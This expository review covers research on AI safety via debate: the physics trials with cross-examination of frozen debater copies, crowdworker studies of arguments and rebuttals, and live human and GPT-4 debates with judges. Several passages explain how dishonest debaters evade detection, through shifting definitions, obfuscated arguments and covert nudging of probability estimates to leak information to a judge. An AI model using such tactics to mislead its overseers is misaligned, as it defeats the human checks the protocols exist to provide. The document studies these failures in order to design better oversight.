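The trials continued into 2020 with judges recruited through Positly, a service that finds participants for online studies. Many of their verdicts were poor, which Barnes and Christiano put down at least partly to inattention or weak critical reasoning. They wrote a screening test of five reasoning questions and added a quiz of physics problems much easier than the ones in the debates. They accepted only people who answered all the reasoning questions correctly and got at least one of the physics problems wrong.

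The screening tested for physics knowledge and reasoning skill separately. It turned away people who did well on the physics quiz because a judge who knows the physics does not need the debate. It tested reasoning because a judge who reasons badly can reach the wrong verdict even after an excellent debate. The filter was rough, since one mistake on an easy quiz doesn't prove that somebody knows no physics, and Barnes and Christiano don't report how much it improved the verdicts.

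They also needed skilled dishonest debaters, so in August 2020 *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* invited outsiders to try to break the protocol. It also offered $30 an hour to people who would train as honest debaters, ideally for at least five hours a week over two months or more. Barnes planned to start with a few testers, fix any faults in the experiment, and perhaps recruit more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins.

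### Pinning down an argument

To keep debaters on topic, Barnes and colleagues made them narrow the dispute in every round. Each debater supported a position with two to four claims, using 250 characters in all, and then had another 250 to object to the other's argument. The other debater either conceded or challenged each objection, and one of the challenged objections became the subject of the next round. When no challenged objections remained, or the debate reached a fixed depth, the judge decided the latest round, and whoever won it won the whole debate. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Barnes described this as two models that have a whole tree of arguments and follow one path down it until they reach something a person can check.

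The judge had to assume that at least one debater never lied or misled. Under that assumption, a debater the judge catches lying must lose, and any claim both debaters accept must be true. A false assumption does no harm in theory, because honesty is still the best strategy if an honest debater beats every dishonest one. In training it could be a problem, because two debaters who both lie might get no reward for lying a little less.

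A toy debate about prime numbers shows how the narrowing works, and how a debater can escape it. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The honest debater traces the error to the claim that five of them are no greater than 10, when only four are. The dishonest debater defends this by claiming that two primes lie "between 5 and 10". If that range includes 5, the claim is true, since 5 and 7 are both prime, but the total then counts 5 twice. If the range excludes 5, the addition works but the claim is false. The dishonest debater can choose whichever meaning answers the objection.

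In this case, a single question would settle what "between" means. Physics questions caused more trouble because defining a concept precisely can take more words than the debaters have. One debate was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. But "the iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air inside it. Once the iceberg sinks lower, the ice alone takes up more space below the waterline, but the ice and air together do not, because their weight has hardly changed. The argument relies on the first meaning to show that displacement increases and on the second to show that the tub overflows.

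An honest debater could explain this to the judge, but that was difficult in 250 characters and did not work reliably. The judge also could not simply penalise vague language, because honest debaters were vague too.

### Questioning a copy of the opponent

Barnes and colleagues' solution was to let debaters question an earlier version of their opponent. Suppose Alice is honest and wants to pin Bob down on something he wrote. Cross-examination then goes as follows:

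1. Alice picks one of Bob's earlier claims, objections or answers and writes a question about it, in at most 200 characters.
2. The question goes to a copy of Bob, frozen at the moment when he had just written that text. The copy does not know what has happened since, including which part of his argument Alice has attacked.
3. The copy answers, also in at most 200 characters.
4. Alice can put the same question to several fresh copies, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to use.
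5. She can then quote the question and answer to the judge in place of an argument of her own.

The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only what Alice quotes. Alice can also do it before deciding which of Bob's claims to challenge.

In the iceberg debate, Alice asks the copy of Bob whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the volume of ice and air below the waterline or only to the ice. If the copy usually says only the ice, Alice attacks the last step of Bob's argument. Although more ice is below the water, the total displacement has not necessarily gone up, so the tub need not overflow. If the copy usually says ice and air, she attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking. The present Bob might prefer the other definition, but the copy answers as Bob would have before he knew which one would help him.

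The copy may also refuse to answer, or insist that neither description is right. Alice can then rephrase the question to meet the objection and, if that fails, show the judge that Bob is being evasive. Barnes and colleagues are less sure about this case, and suspect that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the rule. Still, Bob has to say something definite to make an argument, and he can hardly rely on a claim later if he will not say whether it is true when Alice asks.

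### Why copies raise the theoretical limit

Without cross-examination, a debate in which the judge reads only a short transcript can settle only problems in PSPACE, which are those a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory. This holds even if the debaters have unlimited computing power, because a computer could work out who would win by trying every possible continuation of the debate in turn, using no more memory than one transcript takes up.

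In the halving game, this limit appears when the program's state is too long for Alice to write down. Suppose Alice is now the one lying about the result of a long computation. She can only summarise the state at the midpoint, and a summary may fit an enormous number of exact states. As in the iceberg problem, but on a larger scale, she can mean one of them when Bob attacks the first half and another when he attacks the second.

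With cross-examination, Bob can ask a copy of Alice for any single bit of the state at any step. The copies cannot consult one another and do not know what he will do with the answer. To avoid contradicting herself, Alice must fix a complete record of the computation in advance and answer every question from it. If the record ends in a false result, it must contain an incorrect step. Bob knows everything Alice knows, including how her copies would answer, so he can find that step by binary search as though she had written the whole record down. The judge then checks the few bits involved. If Alice changes one of those bits at the last moment, Bob quotes a copy that gave a different answer.

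Alice has in effect committed herself to a document far too long for anyone to read. This takes debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of questions where a yes answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time, though the proof may be exponentially long. Debate gains this extra power only if the debaters have unlimited computing power. Cross-examination exposes a debater who changes stories, but it does not help against an obfuscated argument, whose author tells one consistent story and doesn't know where the flaw is either. Barnes discovered this while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. The honest side was fairly sure that an argument from Bernoulli's principle was wrong but could not say where.

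The rule can still save the judge work when the debaters have realistic limits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use it in their doubly-efficient protocols of 2023, where it makes the judge's workload depend mainly on the length of a single question for human judgment instead of growing with the amount of memory the computation uses. They also use copies to stop Alice from rigging random events. Each debater asks a copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1, then they add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part. If either number is truly random, so is the result, and neither copy can adjust its number to suit the other's.

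Barnes and colleagues also worry about training. A dishonest debater benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent, but all copies of that debater have to give the same answer. The researchers compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of one another and teammates lose unless they make the same move. Any method that lets teammates match each other also lets the other team predict them. The researchers suspect that this game has no equilibrium, in which case training might never settle down.

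### Two substitutes for copying a person

A language model is easy to copy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that one need only query the same model with the earlier messages of the debate removed from its context. Human debaters remember the whole debate, so Barnes and colleagues had to imitate the rule.

One method was backtracking. The debaters discussed in advance what they meant by their terms. If Bob later answered a question in a way that Alice had not expected, the debate returned to the point where the term first appeared. Bob then committed to a definition, and they replayed the debate from there, with Alice free to make different choices. Once a debate ran to the end without backtracking, both debaters had correctly predicted every answer they wanted to use. The method required good faith, because a debater who was about to lose could otherwise keep sending the debate back.

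The other method used teams of two. In the version that Barnes and colleagues first proposed but had not tested, each player's partner left the room while the players debated and wrote notes on what they meant. If Alice suspected that Bob had changed his meaning, his partner came back, read the debate up to the original statement and answered the same question as Bob. Alice's partner then read the whole debate and tried to guess which answer came from whom. A correct guess won the debate. If Bob had been consistent, the answers would look alike and the guess would have a 50 per cent chance of being right. A commenter pointed out that, even if a wrong guess lost the debate, a team with less than a 50 per cent chance of winning otherwise would do better to guess.

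Barnes and Christiano later described a simpler version, in which the partner reads the debate up to the original statement and then answers all the questions about it. Debaters therefore have a reason to write clear notes for their partners.

### Paying to continue, and scoring probabilities

The new structure also created odd incentives for debaters who cared only about winning. A dishonest debater with a 10 per cent chance of winning gains by raising any objection with more than a 10 per cent chance of success, even a weak one. An honest debater who expects to win anyway may do better to concede a bad objection than to risk the debate on it. Judges therefore could not assume that a conceded objection was good, although under the early rules they were supposed to assume roughly that.

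Someone also had to choose which objection the next round would be about. To make the test harder, the team at first let the dishonest debater choose. If a random draw gives each side the choice about half the time, a dishonest debater can return to the same question whenever it wins the draw, and the debate may never reach a claim that the judge can understand.

Under Barnes and Christiano's remedy, called recursion payments, both debaters say after each round whether they will give up a small part of their score to decide where the debate goes next. If neither will, the debate ends. If only one will, that debater chooses, and if both will, a random draw decides between them. Suppose choosing requires giving up 2 points and Alice has found a flaw that she expects to be worth 30. She gains by giving up the points, while an opponent who only wants to stall loses 2 points each time. In their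 later experiment, Michael and colleagues penalized the judge for continuing. Recursion payments instead penalize the debaters, who are more likely to know whether there is anything left to find. However, an honest debater who knows that an argument is wrong but can't locate the error has little reason to give up points.

Their other main change to the rewards was the switch to a proper scoring rule, so that a debater who says 99.99 per cent no longer beats one who honestly says 98. Scored by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to what turned out to be true, the two debaters fare as follows:

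| Outcome | Chance | Score for saying 98% (bits) | Score for saying 99.99% (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | 98% | −0.03 | −0.0001 |
| The claim is false | 2% | −5.64 | −13.29 |
| Expected score | | −0.14 | −0.27 |

The honest debater scores about 0.12 bits higher on average, but only because of the rare cases in which the claim is false. In a run of 50 such debates, there is a 36 per cent chance that every claim is true, in which case the dishonest debater scores higher every time. Training on expected score therefore has to average over many debates before it reliably rewards honesty here.

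Separate probabilities can also misrepresent what a debater believes. Suppose the dishonest argument needs both A and B to be true, and the honest debater is sure that one of them is false but has no idea which. Giving each a 50 per cent chance would suggest a 25 per cent chance that both are true, when the debater believes the chance is zero. Barnes and Christiano therefore had debaters state later probabilities assuming that the earlier claims were true. The honest debater can then say that A has a 50 per cent chance, and that B has no chance if A is true.

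### What became of cross-examination

Barnes and colleagues write that cross-examination seemed to help in practice and looked promising in several examples. There appears to be no controlled test, with people or AI models, that compares the same kinds of debate with and without debaters questioning each other. Michael and colleagues knew of the physics trials but chose free-text debates with quotations, in which the judge asks the questions. They also set a lower bar than 90 per cent accuracy. In their view, debate can be useful even if it leaves some questions unsettled, as long as judges avoid being confidently wrong. Elasky and colleagues compare debate with consultancy and with showing the judge only the answer, but do not test cross-examination.

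Theorists have developed the idea further, though they don't all mean the same thing by it. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use "cross-examination" for a game in which one debater writes out a computation and the other points to a faulty gate, with no questioning of copies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) considers all existing debate protocols, including cross-examination, insufficient in some way. One of the open research problems listed in AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* is to find a protocol that brings back counterarguments and cross-examination while keeping prover-estimator debate's protection against obfuscated arguments.

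Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, describe a problem that remains even when the verdict is right. In the doubly-efficient protocol, Alice estimates a probability at each step, and Bob cannot win by challenging an estimate that is only slightly off. Alice can therefore nudge her estimates up or down to convey information the judge never asked for. Each nudge reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose that the cross-examiner also look for discrepancies that persist across several rounds, which limits this tactic but gives the judge more work. Their analysis is mathematical, and it is not yet known whether a trained model would use the tactic.

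Competitive debaters have for decades used a simpler kind of cross-examination that doesn't involve copies. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, proposes borrowing from American policy debate, in which two teams of two argue for about 90 minutes. In the high-school version, each speaker gives an eight-minute opening speech and then answers an opponent's questions for three minutes. Five-minute rebuttals follow, and nobody may introduce a new argument during them. The post recommends this ban on new arguments as a remedy for AI critics that learn to save their best point for the final turn, when nobody can reply.

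In comments under the post, two former competitive debaters who have worked on AI debate doubted that much of this would transfer. David Africa thought human debating was more useful as a source of warnings, since debaters learn to talk very fast and use buzzwords when judges reward it. Ethan Elasky objected that full opening speeches limit debate to arguments short enough to state in full, while the theory is meant for arguments far too long for that. He suggested recursion payments instead, which would let a debater faced with a bad argument at the last moment pay for another round to answer it. The post's author offered no experimental results but suggested comparing the policy-debate rules with a simpler protocol.

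## Experiments with paid writers and judges working against the clock

The rules of the physics trials changed too often for the results to yield a rate of correct verdicts. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues fixed the rules, hired writers and judges online, and had some judges answer without seeing any arguments, for comparison. Neither the opening arguments nor the rebuttals the researchers added later made judges more accurate.

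### Opening arguments and ninety seconds

The questions came from a draft of QuALITY. For each question, Parrish and colleagues paired the correct answer with a wrong one that either at least three of five hurried readers had picked or more than half of the careful readers had named the best decoy. A writer read the whole story and argued for one of the two answers in at most 500 characters, supported by one to three quotations of up to 250 characters each. Writers defended right and wrong answers about equally often.

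The writers came from the freelancing site Upwork, where the job drew 112 applications. Parrish and colleagues invited 26 applicants to a paid test, and 24 completed it by writing ten arguments about a new story. Two researchers scored how convincing each argument was, how useful its quotations were, and how closely someone would have to read it to reach a decision, and the team hired the top 14 writers.

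The judges came from Mechanical Turk. Of 400 workers who took a short reading test, 249 scored above the 90 per cent threshold and 194 went on to judge. A judge could study the question and the two answers for as long as they liked before starting a 90-second timer, which opened the full story. Clicking on a quotation took the judge to its place in the text. When the time ran out, everything disappeared and the judge had 30 seconds to choose.

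A judge earned 15 cents per question and another 40 for a correct answer. The low base rate was meant to discourage guessing, but a judge who flipped a coin would still average 35 cents a question and finish much faster than a careful judge, who would average 44 cents by being right 72 per cent of the time. The main protection against guessing was probably the trick questions, which made up about a tenth of the work. In some of these, the wrong answer came with an argument or quotations from a different question, so anyone paying attention would reject it. Judges who got fewer than 60 per cent of the trick questions right lost access to the job, but this happened to only 6.2 per cent of judges.

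Each judge worked under three conditions but never saw the same question twice. They had either the story alone, the story with both sides' quotations, or the story with quotations and arguments. Parrish and colleagues break down the accuracy by how they had picked the wrong answer:

| Why the wrong answer was tempting | Story only | With quotations | With quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
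| Hurried readers often picked it | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers called it the best decoy | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| Both (about half the questions) | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

Quotations raised accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points. Adding the arguments then lowered it by 2 to 5 points in every row of the results table, though Parrish and colleagues conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect.

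The condition in the middle column still included part of the debate, because the judge saw the passages that two writers with opposing goals had picked from the story as the best support for their answers. The experiment therefore tested whether the writers' prose added anything to this evidence, and it did not.

Judges may have barely read the prose in the arguments. Two full-length arguments total about 170 words, which takes about 40 seconds to read at 250 words a minute. But the median judge spent 57 seconds on a question with arguments and 54 on one without, so judges either skimmed the arguments or read them instead of something else. In a survey afterwards, 51 of 91 judges said they used the arguments. Another 21 said they ignored them, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. Accuracy was higher among judges who read the quotations, but not among those who read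 the arguments.

Judges who did well with arguments also tended to do well with only the story (a correlation of 0.43). This suggests the task largely measured how good people were at searching a text quickly.

### What swayed the judges

The arguments still influenced verdicts. Judges were 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose an answer for every ten extra words in its argument. Each extra quotation added 4.2 points when judges could also read the arguments and 2.8 points when they saw only quotations. If judges could read the arguments, a writer who supplied three quotations instead of one could expect to gain about 8 points, a larger effect than the arguments had on accuracy in any row of the table.

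Arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long, so judges could not use length to tell which answer was right. Parrish and colleagues also looked for words that distinguished winning arguments from losing ones and found none. The most common words in both were typical of old science fiction, such as "earth", "ship" and "planet".

A designer can remove much of this influence by giving both sides the same number of quotations and roughly the same number of words. A maximum length doesn't do this, because one side can still write less than the other. A model trained on such unbalanced arguments would also learn that longer ones win.

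### What the writers' pay rewarded

For each story, a writer received $18 plus a bonus for every judge who picked the answer they had defended. The bonus was 10 cents if that answer was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend. In the second study, with rebuttals, the bonuses rose to 20 and 75 cents. If judges are right 72 per cent of the time, a writer can expect the following from each judge:

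| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Judge accuracy at which both pay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening arguments | 0.72 × 10 = 7 cents | 0.28 × 50 = 14 cents | 83% |
| Rebuttals | 0.72 × 20 = 14 cents | 0.28 × 75 = 21 cents | 79% |

Writers' earnings in the first study fit this estimate. A separate group of 55 crowdworkers gave the verdicts that determined the bonuses, with five judging each question. An average story had 14.2 questions and so produced 71 verdicts. The average bonus was $7.43, or 10.5 cents per verdict. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, that implies judges were right about 73 per cent of the time.

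The researchers assigned the positions, so writers could not choose the better-paid side. But they could choose where to spend their effort, and in the first study winning one more judge for a wrong answer earned them five times as much as winning one for a right answer. Nobody told the writers which answer was correct until the verdicts came in, but someone who has just read the story will usually know. A writer short of time would therefore do best to spend more of it on the misleading arguments than on the honest ones.

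There is little sign that this happened. Four of the researchers later rated a sample of the arguments out of ten, by how close each came to the best argument they could imagine. Arguments for right answers averaged 7.5 and those for wrong answers 7.2. The bonus made up only about 29 per cent of a writer's pay, which may have weakened its effect. The higher rate for wrong answers, meant to keep writers trying on the harder half of the job, may also have worked.

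The payment scheme makes sense for a dataset that needs persuasive arguments on both sides. It would be a poor one for testing whether debate rewards honesty, because the two writers' rewards were not opposed. Together they earned 10 cents when a judge was right and 50 cents when a judge was wrong. A writer allowed to pick a position would have earned about twice as much by defending the wrong answer. The scheme also paid the same whether a writer convinced the judge with a sound argument or a trick.

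### Adding a round of rebuttals

The obvious objection to the first study was that the writers never answered each other. For the second, Parrish and colleagues kept the existing arguments and hired new freelancers to write a rebuttal to each. They received 32 proposals, invited 15 people to take a paid test, and hired the best 10 of the 14 who took it (an appendix to the paper gives the number hired as 12). They graded the test partly on whether each rebuttal addressed the opposing argument and gave evidence against it.

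Parrish and colleagues also screened their judges, hiring 32 of 144 applicants on Upwork. They chose partly on the basis of two short writing samples, one of them a persuasive story about the applicant's favourite fruit, and preferred teachers, writers and lawyers to programmers and doctors. In a pilot, these judges gave a verdict after the opening arguments, another after the rebuttals, and a third after up to five minutes with the story the arguments were about. The 16 who were most accurate on the third verdict went on to the main experiment. This process selected for skill at finding an answer in a text, which may differ from skill at weighing arguments.

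Writers' bonuses also depended on the third verdict. This improved on the first scheme because a lie that could be exposed by five minutes with the story was unlikely to earn anything. However, an abstention counted as a win for the wrong side, so a writer defending a wrong answer only needed to confuse the judge.

In the main experiment, judges could see the story throughout and had five minutes for each of two verdicts. One condition showed them arguments and quotations, and the other only the quotations. Halfway through, Parrish and colleagues changed the judges' bonuses to encourage them to abstain when unsure. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that were right, wrong and abstentions:

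| Judge's bonus scheme and material | Before rebuttals | After rebuttals |
|---|---|---|
| Original scheme, quotations only | 74.8 / 17.1 / 8.0 | 74.8 / 17.5 / 7.7 |
| Original scheme, quotations and arguments | 72.8 / 20.4 / 6.8 | 72.2 / 20.7 / 7.1 |
| Stricter scheme, quotations only | 63.3 / 13.7 / 23.0 | 66.7 / 13.7 / 19.6 |
| Stricter scheme, quotations and arguments | 60.6 / 13.3 / 26.1 | 64.7 / 13.3 / 22.0 |

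Under the original bonus scheme, the rebuttals made almost no difference. Under the stricter one, the share of correct verdicts rose by about 4 percentage points after the rebuttals, compared with 3 points among judges who saw only the extra quotations. Excluding abstentions, Parrish and colleagues found no significant effect of arguments, rebuttals or bonus scheme on accuracy. Their statistics imply that the analysis covered only 13 judges, so the experiment could easily have missed a benefit or harm of a few points.

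The rebuttals failed even though most of them responded to the opposing argument. In the sample that the researchers read closely, 90 per cent of the rebuttals defending right answers and 85 per cent of those defending wrong ones clearly did so. Their quality was also good, averaging 7.9 and 7.1 out of ten respectively.

A debate picked at random for the paper shows that a competent rebuttal can add little. The question is what mainly concerns an alien ship that has captured some people. The correct answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to the bounty hunters who are after them. The honest side first quotes the ship pleading with a passenger not to hurt himself, then notes that the story contains no mention of bounty hunters. The dishonest side infers that there are bounty hunters because the ship has several masters who want undamaged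 captives. In the rebuttals, the honest side repeats that there are no bounty hunters and adds that the masters want to examine the passengers. The dishonest side calls the honest argument deceptive for hiding the masters' ill intent.

The decisive point was already in an opening argument, and a judge with the story open could confirm it by searching for "bounty", so two more paragraphs of accusation would not help much.

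### Paying judges to admit they don't know

In the first study, judges had to pick an answer. The second gave judges a seven-point slider that ran from full confidence in one answer to full confidence in the other, with abstention in the middle. Each position paid a different bonus, and these bonuses determine how confident a judge should be before moving away from the middle.

Under the original scheme, abstaining paid 15 cents. Moving the slider one notch paid 30 cents if the judge was right and cost 5 if wrong. If *p* is the probability of being right, moving beats abstaining when 30*p* − 5(1 − *p*) > 15, which means that *p* must exceed 20/35, or about 57 per cent. The same calculation gives the range in which each position pays best:

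| Slider position | Original bonus, right / wrong (cents) | Best when confidence is | Stricter bonus, right / wrong (cents) | Best when confidence is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 15 | below 57% | 20 | below 71% |
| Slightly confident | 30 / −5 | 57–62.5% | 35 / −17 | 71–76% |
| Moderately confident | 45 / −30 | 62.5–67% | 40 / −33 | 76–81% |
| Completely confident | 60 / −60 | above 67% | 45 / −55 | above 81% |

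Parrish and colleagues give the thresholds for answering as 60 and 75 per cent, and for complete confidence as 70 and 85 per cent. They calculated expected bonuses only in steps of five percentage points and reported the first step at which the bolder choice paid more, so the true thresholds are 3 or 4 points lower.

The table also shows a weakness in the slider. Under the original scheme, a judge who was 70 per cent sure and one who was 99 per cent sure both did best by moving it all the way to the end. Each position in between was worth using only within a band of about five points of confidence, and few people know their own confidence that precisely. A logarithmic rule, such as the one Michael and colleagues adopted later, rewards judges for distinguishing between 70 and 99 per cent.

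Judges' decisions depended on more than pay. Under the original pay scheme, they were more confident than Parrish and colleagues expected and abstained only about 7 per cent of the time. In a survey, several said that they disliked appearing indecisive, or that they had thought the job was to choose whichever answer sounded more correct. Parrish and colleagues therefore introduced the stricter scheme with a note saying that knowing when to abstain was a key part of the task, and that nobody would lose the job for abstaining often.

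Abstentions roughly tripled under the stricter scheme. Among judges who had read the arguments and rebuttals, they rose by 15 points, while right verdicts fell by 7.5 points and wrong ones by 7.4, so the verdicts these judges gave up had been right only about half the time. Judges who saw only quotations gave up about two right verdicts for every wrong one. The stricter scheme therefore removed more of the errors where arguments were present, and the small disadvantage of reading arguments disappeared. Of the verdicts judges gave after the rebuttals, 83 per cent were right whether or not the judges had read arguments, compared with 78 per cent with arguments and 81 per cent without under the original scheme.

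The bonuses probably don't explain all of this change, because the note went out at the same time and the judges had had more practice by then. Elasky and colleagues argue that when verdicts are used to train a model, rewarding a wrong answer does more harm than withholding a reward from a right one. If so, cutting wrong verdicts from 21 to 13 in 100 may be worth losing a similar number of right ones.

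### Better writers through feedback and selection

Parrish and colleagues didn't vary the writers' pay or training, so their studies can't show whether different treatment would have produced more useful arguments. The nearest evidence comes from a related job, writing hard questions. Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, randomly assigned crowdworkers to write reading-comprehension questions in one of four ways:

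- The baseline group simply wrote questions.
- The justification group also wrote a short explanation of the reasoning each question required.
- The expert-feedback group took a tutorial and then went through three practice rounds, after each of which experts graded their questions, sent comments and dropped the weakest fifth of the writers.
- The crowd-feedback group did the same, except that experts graded only the first practice round and the best crowdworkers graded the other two.

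Each group produced about 1,500 questions. A good question for this purpose is one that people agree on but a language model gets wrong. On questions where every human checker chose the same answer, people outscored RoBERTa, a model of the time, by 13.9 points in the expert-feedback group and 7.0 in the baseline group. The gaps were 6.7 and 2.9 points with UnifiedQA, a stronger model.

Feedback from other crowdworkers was less useful, with gaps of 9.7 and 1.4 points. The crowdworkers agreed with one another much less than the experts did when grading the same questions (0.33 against 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so writers were promoted or dropped partly at random. Crowd feedback also cost more than expert feedback, at $5 per finished question against $4.23, including the experts' time. Questions in the baseline group cost $1.75 each.

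Asking the workers for explanations did not improve the questions. In a sample of the explanations, about 48 per cent were copies or near-copies, and nearly all of these were trivial, such as a remark that the question required good and deep knowledge. The workers received extra pay for writing an explanation, regardless of its quality.

Nangia and colleagues' experts were language-processing researchers and the passages covered everyday subjects, so the experts' advantage was in recognising a good question rather than in knowing the subject. This is a reason to have a few skilled people grade the writers early when building a debate dataset. However, feedback was given and weak writers were dropped after every round, so the study cannot separate the two effects, and writing a question is a different skill from defending an answer. The harder questions were also no better for training a model,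 although the datasets may have been too small to show a benefit.

For QuALITY, Pang and colleagues hired 22 writers, most with degrees or experience in literature or teaching, and paid a bonus for each question that most hurried readers got wrong and careful readers got right. A question that was merely confusing earned no bonus because careful readers missed it too. In the first debate study, only hurried judges read the arguments, so a confusing argument could still earn the full bonus. A similar rule for debate could pay a writer for persuading a hurried judge only if a careful reader then found the argument accurate. That would rule out lying but still allow misleading selections of true facts, which a dataset of arguments for wrong answers needs.

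Answers written by specialists can also be disputed. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test written by specialists in many fields, expert reviewers disagreed with an estimated 15.4 per cent of the answers in the public set. In a sample from biology, chemistry and health, the rate was about 18 per cent after several reviewers had checked each question and its writer had replied to objections. Counting every question to which at least one reviewer objected would have raised it to 25 per cent. A debate experiment that scores judges against such answers will count some correct verdicts as mistakes.

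### Why the arguments didn't help

The time limit explains little on its own. In the first study's pilot, Parrish and colleagues tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, and the extra time made almost no difference to judges who had arguments to read. In the second study, they set a five-minute limit based on how long good judges had taken, and that didn't help either.

Access to the story matters more. At 250 words a minute, a 5,000-word story takes 20 minutes to read, so a judge can read about 7 per cent of it in ninety seconds and half of it in two five-minute sessions. A judge who can read half of the text and search the rest does not depend much on what two debaters say about it, especially when one of them must be misleading. Michael and colleagues suggest this as one explanation. Judges also had less room to improve. In the second study, judges who saw only quotations were already right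 in 81 per cent of the verdicts they gave under the original scheme, and even careful readers disagree with the official answer on about one hard question in ten.

Adding the rebuttals to existing arguments may also have affected the results. Rebuttals can expose lies or deter them, and in theory debate gets much of its force from deterrence. But the original writers didn't expect a reply, and the rebuttal writers knew that nobody would answer them, so the prospect of a reply couldn't deter either group from lying. The experiment therefore tested only exposure, and even in that test, nobody answered the dishonest side's rebuttals.

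Judges could not ask questions either, so a judge who wondered why the ship's masters had to be bounty hunters could not ask the writer who had claimed it.

Some of the questions were also a matter of opinion. Parrish and colleagues found two broad kinds of debate. In one, an answer was plainly false, and its defender had to lie or quote out of context. In the other, the question called for interpretation, such as what the mood of a story was, and both answers were defensible, so quotations could not settle it. In a later experiment on the same kind of question, Michael and colleagues had debaters rate the official answers. The debaters called 10 per cent of them ambiguous and another 3 per cent probably or definitely wrong, which puts the best achievable accuracy at about 92.5 per cent. The ceiling in the 2022 studies was probably lower, because their questions were filtered less, but probably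 still far above the 72 per cent that judges reached in the first study.

Michael and colleagues got a positive result after hiding the story, letting judges ask questions and leaving the length of the debate open. Because they made all three changes at once, their result does not show which of these explanations is right. Rebuttals also failed to help in studies run under quite different conditions. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, AI judges were as accurate after one turn as after two, in line with earlier findings by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that, on code and logic problems, an opening speech from a critic worked as well as a full debate. None of those judges was a crowdworker working against a timer, so haste cannot be the whole reason that a second round adds so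 little.

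## Live debates between people, with a judge who can ask questions

In the 2022 experiments, debates had at most one rebuttal, and the judges could not ask the writers questions. Michael and colleagues instead ran live sessions in which judges questioned the debaters after every round and decided when to stop, but could not open the story. The judges found the right answer in 84 per cent of debates between people, compared with 74 per cent of consultancies.

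### Nineteen participants and 413 sessions

The 12 undergraduates from the university debate team had each competed for at least a year. Six of the researchers also took part, as did a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. The 19 participants served as both debaters and judges, but nobody judged more than one question about the same story.

Michael and colleagues kept only those of QuALITY's HARD questions that every careful reader had answered correctly and that needed more than a sentence or two of the story, since a single quotation might otherwise settle the debate. In 91 per cent of debates, judges initially gave each side a 45 to 55 per cent chance of being right.

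Debaters wrote their opening arguments at the same time, using up to 750 characters each, so neither could frame the question for the other. The dishonest debater also had to invent a story without first seeing the honest debater's case. After that they took turns, but the judge saw neither speech until both were finished, because dishonest debaters often take longer to write and the delay could have given them away.

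The table includes sessions in which GPT-4 took the place of the human debaters or consultant. All the judges were people.

| | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Bits gained per round | Average judge score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 0.09 | −0.89 | 0.11 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 0.01 | −1.24 | 0.17 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 0.00 | −1.20 | 0.16 |
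| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 0.01 | −1.16 | 0.17 |

Human debates needed less evidence as well as fewer rounds. They revealed 3.5 per cent of the story on average, compared with 5.8 per cent in human consultancies, and consultants quoted more per round than the two debaters combined. Michael and colleagues suspect that a consultant has to prove everything because nobody can object, whereas a debater's claim becomes more believable when the opponent doesn't challenge it.

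Calibration error is the typical gap between how sure judges said they were and how often they were right. It was lowest in human debates, but even there, when judges were at least 95 per cent sure, they were right only 88 per cent of the time. A judge who says 99 per cent in such cases averages −0.81 under the logarithmic rule, compared with −0.53 for a judge who says 88 per cent. Below 90 per cent, judges tended to be too cautious in human debates and too confident in human consultancies.

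Some judges did much better than others. The best two, who also co-wrote the study, were right in all 36 human debates they judged, while everyone else was right about 80 per cent of the time. Luck probably exaggerates the differences, since each person judged few debates. The study's statistical model implies that a judge one standard deviation above the average would be right about 90 per cent of the time, and a judge one standard deviation below it about 80 per cent. Even this gap is as large as the one between debate and consultancy.

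### When another round is worth its cost

Judges lost 0.05 from their logarithmic score each time they continued to another round. Suppose a judge is 70 per cent sure of answer A. Stopping now has an expected score of −0.88, before subtracting penalties for earlier rounds. If the next round is equally likely to move the judge to 90 per cent or to 50, the expected score after it is the average of −0.47 and −1, or about −0.73. The gain of about 0.15 bits exceeds the 0.05 penalty, so the judge should continue. If the round would only move the judge to 75 or 65 per cent, the gain is less than 0.01 bits, so the judge should stop. The gain equals the penalty when the round would move the judge about 12 percentage points in either direction.

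The penalty of 0.05 per round that Michael and colleagues chose was stiffer than their example suggests. They chose it because a judge who goes from 90 to 92 per cent sure gains more than that in expected score. But a judge who expects to be 92 per cent sure after the next round should already say 92. An honest judge should expect possible moves up and down to balance out, and at 90 per cent another round makes up for the penalty only if the move is likely to be seven or eight points.

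In human debates, judges gained an average of 0.09 bits per round, almost twice the scoring penalty for each round. In human consultancies, they gained only 0.01 bits per round, a fifth of the penalty. A judge who gave each answer 50 per cent and stopped immediately would have scored −1, which is higher than the average in every condition except human debate. The per-round gains are averages over all the rounds, so they don't show how much the last round added.

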